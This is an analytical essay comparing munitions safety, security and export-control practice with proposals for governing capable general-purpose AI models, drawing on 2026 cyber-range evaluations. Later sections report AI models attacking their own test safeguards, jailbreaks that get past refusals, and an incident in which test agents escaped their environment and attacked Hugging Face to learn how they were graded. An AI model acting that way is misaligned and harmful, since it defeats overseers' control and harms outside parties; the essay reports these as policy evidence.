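# Where the comparison between munitions safety and general-purpose AI models breaks down

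## How munitions are kept safe and what that practice assumes

A munition is a weapon, round of ammunition or explosive item designed to produce a specified destructive effect, such as a shell, missile, mine or demolition charge. Armed forces hold large stocks of munitions, often for decades, and the people who spend the most time near them are factory workers, drivers, storekeepers and gun crews, whom nobody means to hurt. In *Common Low-cost IM Explosive Program*, Patel (2011), a US Army programme engineer, counts 17 major munitions incidents since 1926, with more than 600 casualties, more than 1,600 injuries and over $4 billion in losses. Armed forces have developed rules to reduce such harm without making the weapons less deadly.

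Some people who work on AI policy see munitions rules as a precedent for AI models that are dangerous when they work well. Others think the similarity is too weak to base policy on. Much of the disagreement depends on the assumptions behind munitions rules. The US rules are a convenient example because most of them are published.

### Accidents, theft and transfer

Used loosely, "munitions safety" covers three jobs, which different offices do under different documents. System safety aims to prevent accidents, such as a shell going off in a truck. Physical security and use control aim to stop theft and unauthorised firing. Transfer control determines who may receive the weapon. Success at one of these jobs is little evidence of success at the others. For example, a missile that never explodes by accident can still be stolen.

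The main American text on preventing theft is the Department of Defense manual *DoDM 5100.76* (2012), which places sensitive conventional arms, ammunition and explosives in Security Risk Categories I to IV. It excludes nuclear weapons. An Army equipment manual, in its table *Ammunition and Explosives Security Risk Code*, puts ready-to-fire missiles, such as the shoulder-launched Stinger, in Category I, the most sensitive. Category I also applies when a launcher and its explosive rounds are stored together or carried in the same truck, even if they are unassembled. The ranking seems to depend at least as much on how soon a thief could use the weapon as on how much explosive it holds.

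The daily work of keeping munitions safe is mostly counting them and locking them up. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5530.13D* has sections on inventories, access control, custody receipts for small arms, response forces and transport. These duties still apply when munitions leave government hands. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives* (2014) covers munitions held by contractors or moved under foreign military sales. A procurement rule, *223.7201 Policy*, applies the manual's requirements to contracts under which the government gives munitions to a firm or the firm makes them principally for the Department's use, but it exempts commercial products. Use control extends this protection up to the moment of firing. Its strictest form is the coded lock on American nuclear weapons, which prevents anyone without the code from arming them.

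The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 is the legal basis for US control of arms transfers. The State Department licenses companies' sales abroad, and the Defense Department runs government-to-government sales. Foreign buyers promise to use the weapons for agreed purposes and not to transfer them without US consent. US officials may later check that the weapons are where the buyer said they would be. Export rules cover technical data as well as hardware, so a drawing of a missile part can need a licence.

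### What counts as a mishap

The central text on accidents is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). It applies to any defence system, from design through use to disposal. When a contract invokes it, its definitions and general requirements are the mandatory minimum.

Munitions safety relies mainly on the definitions of hazard and mishap. A hazard is "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event". That event is the mishap, which the Department of Defense defines as one "resulting in unintentional death, injury", illness, damage or loss. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) describes a chain in which a hazard leads to a mishap, and the mishap leads to an effect. In a magazine, the hazard might be a sensitive explosive near something flammable, the mishap an explosion,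 and the effect the deaths of storekeepers.

A weapon can have a safety programme because only unintentional harm counts as a mishap. If a shell kills the soldiers it was aimed at, no mishap has occurred, but if it bursts in the barrel and kills the gun crew, that is a mishap of the worst category. The definition makes one express exception, for negative environmental impacts from planned events, which would hardly be needed if planned harm counted in general. A safety engineer also cannot ask for a harmless shell, because the stated goal of system safety is acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness".

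The line between intentional and unintentional harm is not always clear, because a shell that hits the right building can also kill the family next door. An amendment to the standard, Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, addresses part of that problem. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendment adds a definition of civilian harm and lists civilian-harm mitigation among the requirements that a programme must identify. The policy behind the amendment called for features such as a way to abort after launch or to reduce the yield. Hales lists no change to the definition of "mishap", so civilian harm seems to have been added as a design requirement, separate from the definition of an accident. Even so, the standard now covers some of the harm a weapon does in use, provided that harm falls outside the lawful target.

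### The process, step by step

The programme manager (the government official answerable for the system) and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They also set up a hazard tracking system that both can read. It records each hazard, its risk ratings, the mitigations chosen, the evidence that those mitigations work, and the formal acceptance of any remaining risk.

Analysts then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with the system, the intended use and the environment. They draw on mishap records and on older systems of the same kind, and they consider what the users know and can do.

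Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level. A Catastrophic mishap could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million. Below these come Marginal, with lost working days or losses from $100,000, and Negligible. Probability runs from A, which an inventory of the item experiences continuously, to E, "Unlikely to occur, but possible", which analysts generally take as less than one in a million. The Department of Defense combines the two ratings in this matrix:

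| Severity | A, Frequent | B, Probable | C, Occasional | D, Remote | E, Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2, Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3, Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4, Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A sixth level, F, means that the mishap can no longer happen, and it removes the hazard from the matrix. Training, warnings and protective equipment never justify assigning this level. The highest severity rating, Catastrophic, covers both one death and the loss of an entire depot, so the scale doesn't distinguish very large accidents from much smaller fatal ones.

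To bring a rating down, engineers work through an order of precedence, which runs from the most effective kind of measure to the least:

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design so that the mishap is less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices, for instance one that interrupts the sequence leading to the mishap.
4. Add devices that detect the danger and warn people.
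5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the last item alone. The Department of the Air Force (2026) gives a numerical reason in its safety rules for the Arnold test complex, which put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. An analyst there who counts a human action as a major mitigation therefore may not claim a probability lower than level C.

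In the remaining steps, the programme puts the chosen measures in place and checks by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that they work. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, an official whose seniority depends on the risk level must accept the remaining risk. If that risk is Serious or High, a user representative must also agree. After the system enters service, the programme office watches for changes in its users, hardware, software and missions. If it finds a new hazard or raises the risk rating of a known one, an official must decide again whether to accept the risk.

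The Department of Defense treats software separately because, it says, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from past data. Programmes instead rate how much control the software has, on a five-step scale from autonomous to no safety impact, and combine that rating with the severity of the possible harm. The result determines how much analysis and testing they must do. For autonomous software that could contribute to a death, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.

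Even people inside the system say machine learning is a gap in the standard. Green reports that MIL-STD-882E has no guidance on it, and quotes the cover letter to a January 2021 draft of its successor, MIL-STD-882F, as calling the existing text "woefully lacking" on the subject. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard as a whole. The Air Force would publish an 882F only if that group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. The Arnold rules, from May 2026, still cite 882E with Change 1.

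### A shell in storage

The M795 is a 155 mm artillery shell with a steel body that holds about 24 pounds of explosive. For years that explosive was TNT. If fire or a bullet reached one stored shell, that shell could detonate and set off others nearby. The Army tested 23 candidate replacements across its artillery and mortar rounds. For the M795 it chose a mixture called IMX-101, and Patel describes a shell redesigned around it, with a fuze plug and a liner that melt in a fire so that the case can vent.

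A hazard entry for the shell, in the format of the Arnold rules, might look like this. The risk codes are illustrative because Patel gives test results but no codes.

| Field | TNT filling | IMX-101 filling, with venting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sensitive explosive close to other shells | Less sensitive explosive close to other shells |
| Cause | Fire, bullets or fragments | The same |
| Effect | Mass detonation; deaths and loss of the store | Burning or a broken shell; a death nearby still possible |
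| Severity | Catastrophic (1) | Catastrophic (1) |
| Probability | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
| Risk | 1D, Serious | 1E, Medium |

TNT fits the Remote category, which the standard defines across an inventory as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur." *Soldiers to get safer artillery rounds* (Vergun, 2013) reports an Army chemical engineer's view that TNT poses no significant threat when people follow normal precautions, and that the Army had used it for at least 90 years. But the list of disasters shows that accidents do happen.

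The new rating is easier to dispute. The TNT shell failed all six of the Army's tests for accidental explosion, while the redesigned shell passed five and failed a newly tightened bullet test. That is a large improvement, but a handful of test shells cannot by themselves establish a rate below one in a million. An analyst might instead leave the probability at Remote and lower the severity to Critical, because a burning shell hurts fewer people. That gives a code of 2D, which is also Medium.

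The risk cannot defensibly be rated Eliminated, because the shell still has to be full of explosive. Changing the filling therefore ranks second in the order of precedence, as a design change that reduces the risk, and the melting plug arguably ranks third, as an engineered feature. The U.S. Army's *Army approves safer explosive to replace TNT* (2010) reports that the new filling has the same lethality as TNT. The Army made its own people safer without reducing the effect on the target, and this is the strongest precedent munitions practice offers.

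### Four assumptions

The shell suits this treatment because of four things that nobody involved had to argue for.

A munition has a fixed purpose. The Department of Defense defines a system by its "designated function within a stated environment with specified results", and without a designated function an analyst could not say which explosions are failures. System safety depends on this assumption the most, but transfer control also depends on it, since a seller who asks why a buyer wants artillery shells learns something from the answer.

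A shell is also a physical object that people can count. Physical security depends almost entirely on this, because a stocktake catches a theft only if the stolen missile is no longer on the rack. Export officials rely on it too when they hold up a shipment or visit a foreign depot. System safety depends on it less, but its probability levels are defined both for a single item and for a whole inventory, and the inventory level means little to an analyst who does not know how many items exist.

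The third assumption is that the people who handle munitions are trained and authorised. It matters most to physical security and use control, because access lists and custody receipts depend on someone having decided who is allowed in. System safety relies on it when using procedures, the last option in the order of precedence, because procedures protect only people whom the service can train and discipline. When a government sells munitions abroad, it depends on assurances from the buyer about the buyer's soldiers.

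Finally, the item has one accountable owner, and all three regimes depend on this. The owner has to accept the remaining risk, answer for a missing missile and apply for the licence. The owner can also change the stock. Once the Army had chosen IMX-101, it could order shells with the new filling and, as Vergun reports, keep firing the TNT ones until they ran out.

Munitions do not always meet the four conditions. When insurgents dig up old artillery shells and wire them into roadside bombs, the conditions on intended purpose, custody, user controls and ownership all fail. But such cases are failures of the system, and armed forces treat them as such. The rules assume that the conditions ordinarily hold.

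### General-purpose models, weights and access

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. To make one, a developer runs a very large amount of text through a program that predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. Further training shapes the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Abilities such as translating Portuguese or finding a fault in a spreadsheet emerge from training, without anyone writing a routine for them, and the developer finds out how far they go largely by trying the model out.

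A trained model is made up of internal numbers called weights, which are stored in one or more ordinary computer files. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023. The largest has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Running a model that size takes more expensive hardware than storing it, but anyone with the files and the hardware can run it, and copying the files leaves the originals in place.

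Developers give people access to models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or contracts for, and users send requests and receive outputs. The developer can require an account, keep logs, screen requests and outputs, and cut off a user's access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer doesn't see their requests, and train it further, including to remove its refusals. A licence may forbid some uses, but it does not technically prevent them.

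Hosted and open-weight models have the same kind of weights, so a thief who copies a hosted model's weights has what a downloader of an open-weight model has, but without permission. However, a developer that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model can alter or withdraw the model on its own servers, and every user gets the change. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

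## The case for handling capable models as munitions are handled

Some people think that the most capable AI models need controls like those on munitions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some models can do serious harm while working exactly as their developers built them.
2. Safety methods that look only for malfunctions miss this kind of harm.
3. Munitions practice already deals with items that are dangerous in normal use. Armed forces limit who may hold and use them, and an official must accept the remaining risk before they go into service.

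The conclusion is that governments or developers should handle models above some level of ability much as munitions are handled. The writers closest to this view each defend part of it, and they want to borrow different things from weapons control. They share a belief about what models can do, and test results from 2026 have made it much easier to defend.

### Harm from a model that works

Most of the new evidence concerns cyberattacks, and much of it comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI testers gave Anthropic's model access to this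 network, told it to attack, and set a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, which did better on The Last Ones and also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems.

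AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Full solves |
|---|---|---|
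| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

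The models had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account for the network's research section, with no instructions on how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

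Several things made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one important set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services directly, though they still had no login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing time or a human guide might well have improved them. The tests don't show how these models would do against an alert security team,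 but they do establish that a model can break into a fairly well-built network by itself.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgment three months earlier. *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

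OpenAI's evidence included a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on them, Astra found and used two new ones. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged its own model against it, so outside results matter more. Zero Energy is a fair, though simulated, test of the second route to Critical. The security company Irregular provides evidence on the first route in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that the model found new flaws in real products, including mobile devices. One flaw was in a widely deployed open-source database, and Astra wrote an attack that ran its own code with the database server's privileges.

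The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is more mixed. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding is serious evidence about capable groups, but it gives much less support to the common fear that a lone amateur with a chatbot could start a pandemic.

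### What a search for malfunctions leaves out

In the AISI tests, the models did what the testers asked, so a record of only malfunctions would have contained little, even for the runs where a model took over the entire network.

OpenAI now plans separately for malicious people using a model and for a model taking harmful actions nobody authorised. To test for unauthorised actions, it gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning roughly that it keeps best to what people have authorised. In the same document, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Astra is probably the best single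 example for the munitions argument, because it is less likely than Sol to take unauthorised actions but more dangerous in the wrong hands.

When a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) succeeds against a hosted model, the misuse is also a malfunction, because developers trained the model to refuse harmful requests and that safeguard failed. A sceptic could say the same of all misuse, but this is less convincing when there was no safeguard in the way. Someone who has the weights may have trained the refusals out, and an approved security tester may have legitimate access to the model's full abilities and then use them against a victim.

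If a thief hits an airliner with a stolen missile, MIL-STD-882E does not count it as a mishap, because the thief meant to do it. People who cite munitions as the remedy for systems that are dangerous when they work as intended must therefore look mostly to physical security and transfer control for precedents. System safety can contribute its procedure for formally accepting risk.

### What each writer would borrow

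The most developed set of controls is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their model is the effort to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and rogue states, and they propose three kinds of measure:

- **Chips.** Governments would keep track of high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features in the chips that report their location.
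- **Weights.** Developers and governments would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- **Use.** AI companies would detect and block malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.

Hendrycks and his co-authors apply most of their proposed counting to chips, which can be counted because, unlike a file of weights, they are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in. Their proposal therefore depends less than it might seem on treating the model itself as the controlled item. Its weakness is that the control is indirect. Chips matter most for training and heavy use, and a thief with stolen weights may need far fewer of them than the developer did.

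Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith, makes the popular version of the case. Smith wrote it during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over military use of the company's models, and it contains two separate arguments.

Smith's first argument is that a state has to keep a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. Smith concludes that if AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, no government will leave a private firm in full control of it. The second argument is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, will soon be more dangerous than any gun, and ordinary people already have them "with no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control". Smith imagines an angry teenager who jailbreaks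 an agent and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory.

The teenager is a thought experiment, and Anthropic's finding about well-resourced groups doesn't show that such a person could succeed. Smith also raises the best objection to his own view, which is that a car can kill a crowd, yet the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would wreck the economy. He accepts that keeping people away from AI agents would cost a great deal too. But the example may support his case more than he allows, because drivers need licences and cars need number plates, so there are many options between a ban and no control.

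Smith suspected that governments had not acted because nobody had yet used an agent as a weapon. It is harder to say now that nobody has, since The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted cyberattacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. However, "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a well-written phishing email to an autonomous break-in.

Writers from arms control are more interested in timing. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) defines anticipatory arms control as an approach that "seeks restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already militarized" or hard to restrict. The three scholars are associated with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. In April 2026, the center brought together more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, US national laboratories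 and universities in Pacific Grove, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

The organisers later issued seven principles. One would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and another would oblige AI developers to help govern risks in advance. None of the seven would limit who may hold a model. Shaw and colleagues want a standing forum where developers, governments and weapons experts can agree on standards and thresholds for nuclear and biological risks. They see this as urgent because restraint becomes harder once a developer has released an ability or a military has built it into its plans. This reasoning is close to the munitions rule that someone must accept a risk before exposing people to it, though Shaw and colleagues leave open who would have the authority to say no.

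OpenAI's handling of Astra was a voluntary version of the same idea. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and planned to give the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Most of these measures would be familiar to a munitions officer. The approval would be less familiar, because OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided that the remaining risk was low enough.

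### What the position does not require

People can hold this view without believing that a model is a weapon. Quarry companies use explosives to break rock, and the authorities still want to know who buys them and how they are stored, because of what a thief could do with them. The same reasoning would apply to a model that mostly writes software but can also break into networks. Smith calls AI agents weapons, but his case for licences and monitoring would still hold if he didn't.

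The case for handling capable models like munitions doesn't require most uses, or even many, to be harmful. If one use in ten million could shut down a hospital system, that might justify a check on users even if every other use were benign. But the share of harmful uses does affect how much the check should inconvenience everyone else. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work, and stricter safeguards would stop more.

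They do need the harm to be severe, and they need the controls to reduce it by enough to be worth their cost.

### From danger to control

The case is weakest on whether the controls would work. If every finding by AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic is correct, then some models need some kind of special handling, but it does not follow that the controls used for stored missiles would work for models.

AISI's tests could not have settled this, because the institute had turned the safeguards off, which is a sensible way to measure ability but gives no information about how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI's jailbreak tests come closer. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone making ten attempts would have about a three in five chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI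 has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals, so the true figure could be far lower. Even so, evidence of this kind would not be enough to approve the door of a munitions magazine.

Limits on possession have a different weakness, because another developer may publish an equally capable model. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by 6 to 10 months in its internal evaluations, and later tests found narrower gaps. AISI warned that this pattern might not hold for the more recent jumps in cyber ability. Even so, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, the institute thinks open-weight models may have abilities comparable to Astra's in 2027. People guarding missiles do not have to worry that someone else will give away working copies next year. If the lag stays this short, custody of the leading models mainly delays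 wider access to similar abilities. That delay may be valuable, but it is a more modest benefit than munitions custody provides.

The arms-control writers concede much of this. Shaw and colleagues say that AI fits poorly with treaties, which have limited things that states can define and monitor, and that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it and what it can access. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings from arms control and opens with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the American and Soviet positions differed only in how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismographs would at least have shown those inspectors where to look, but there is no equivalent for finding an undeclared copy of a model.

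Another approach accepts everything about the danger but concentrates on protecting the targets. This was the NCSC's main response to Zero Energy. Haigh advised organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours, monitor continuously and be able to isolate and recover compromised systems. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Unlike a limit on possession, these measures still help when the attacker is running a model that anyone can download.

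## The case that a general-purpose model is not a weapon

Many opponents of the munitions comparison also recommend protecting the targets. They can accept that GPT-6 Astra is able to break into a company network, but they deny that this makes it a weapon or that weapons controls would suit it, because people use it mostly for ordinary work.

### Three contrasts with nuclear weapons

The clearest statement of this view is about nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations respond to calls from OpenAI's Sam Altman and others for an AI agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, needs no scarce input that governments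 can withhold, and gains strategic value gradually. Most munitions are not nuclear, so each claim also needs to be checked against conventional munitions such as artillery shells.

Kahn and Horowitz note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that arguments about it are hard to separate from arguments about bombs. AI, by contrast, is useful in almost every trade. They take seriously the worry that a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but say that having more people with physics doctorates would also make that easier, and "we don’t regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons."

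Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that regulators can separate peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade, so the United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries under which its partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich. A general-purpose AI model can't be restricted to peaceful uses in the same way, because the system that helps chemists find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

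This argument is stronger when models are compared with ordinary munitions than with nuclear technology. Uranium produces electricity, but an artillery shell has no civilian use, so an army can lock it up without depriving civilians of anything. Quarry explosives are more like a model, but quarrying is one trade, and an authority can license its buyers individually, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release.

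The argument about inputs depends on excludability, or how far someone can keep others from getting a resource. Kahn and Horowitz describe nuclear non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel whose members supply nuclear material to some countries and refuse others. This works only if the refused countries can't get the material elsewhere. Kahn and Horowitz say AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium.

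The obvious reply is to track chips, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept the comparison for chips, because training and running an advanced model requires hardware that is in finite supply. In 2024, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares AI to electricity and treats a complete ban on military AI as unworkable, but it lists restrictions on computing hardware among the ways states might verify a narrower agreement.

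Kahn and Horowitz answer that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms get more out of each chip. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes research on a 2007 US export rule aimed at China. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

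A case from July 2026 gives some support to both sides. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated about level with the best public models from early in the year. The White House alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If so, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, but a leading Chinese developer apparently still found American chips worth the trouble. Chips are probably scarce enough that restricting them can slow a rival developer for some years. Restricting them offers much less protection once a model exists, because stopping its spread will then be next to impossible, according to Klyman and Piliero.

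Ordinary munitions, like general-purpose models, don't depend on a scarce ingredient such as plutonium. Many countries can make steel and TNT, so governments control shells mainly by controlling the finished product. An army can keep a particular shell away from everyone else, but anyone can download a published model. The US government faced a similar problem when it listed encryption software as a munition.

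The argument about strategic value distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons but not from ordinary munitions. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. But Kahn and Horowitz say the same of machine guns and aircraft carriers, so AI resembles most conventional arms in this respect. Armed forces already control more dangerous items more strictly, as with the four Security Risk Categories. AI's value on a particular task can also rise suddenly, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the Zero Energy range.

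Kahn and Horowitz prefer to build on existing institutions and technical standards. The examples they would follow include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, so people who deny that AI is a weapon can still favour strict rules.

### The maker of a general tool

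Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, makes an argument that doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that its maker cannot ensure that nobody will ever use it to do harm.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead.
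3. People with the full model then have far more power than people with the service.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, others will steal the full model or pay to train their own.
5. Humanity's most powerful technology ends up with the rich and the unscrupulous, and society loses the means to defend itself.

In a later statement, which Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Howard compared model makers to the developers of web browsers, calculators and word processors. If they were liable for everything users did, he warned, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

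The opening step is true but proves less than it may seem to. The maker of a shell can't guarantee that nobody will steal it, either. Munitions rules aim for acceptable risk, and a control on models could be worth having if it stopped most serious misuse. The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, because the better the control works, the more power it leaves with whoever has the full model.

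Howard would regulate uses instead of models. People who did harm with a general tool would be liable for it, and the toolmaker usually would not. Rules would cover high-risk applications such as medicine, and anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments could also secure dangerous places, for instance by controlling access to chemical laboratories.

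*How should AI be regulated?* recounts a similar argument from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compares AI to electric motors. A motor is a technology that becomes an application when somebody puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks regulators should deal with the applications. Munitions safety already works this way, since a safety programme assesses the bomb as a system and people don't store ordinary motors in a munitions magazine. But a motor can't build the rest of the bomb, whereas the model in the UK tests needed very little engineering to become a harmful application.

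Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes hundreds of agents attacking the company to find out how the test was graded. If testing counts as use, as Howard could argue, then rules on use would have to cover what a developer does with a model before any customer has it, which is close to regulating development.

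A more basic problem is that penalties come after the harm. Suppose 5,000 people want to use a model for a serious crime, and the threat of punishment deters 99.9% of them. Courts and insurers could cope if the remaining five each committed a fraud, but no verdict could undo the damage if each of them shut down a region's hospitals or released a pathogen. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper Howard was criticising, had warned that sector-specific rules would probably miss some severe, large-scale risks.

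Howard replies that if AI can find a dangerous weakness in infrastructure, it can help defenders find it too. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He may well be right about the size of the job, but attackers can strike before it is finished. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate was less reassuring than he thought, because a model can become good at breaking into networks long before it transforms the economy.

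### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed alternative to controlling models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

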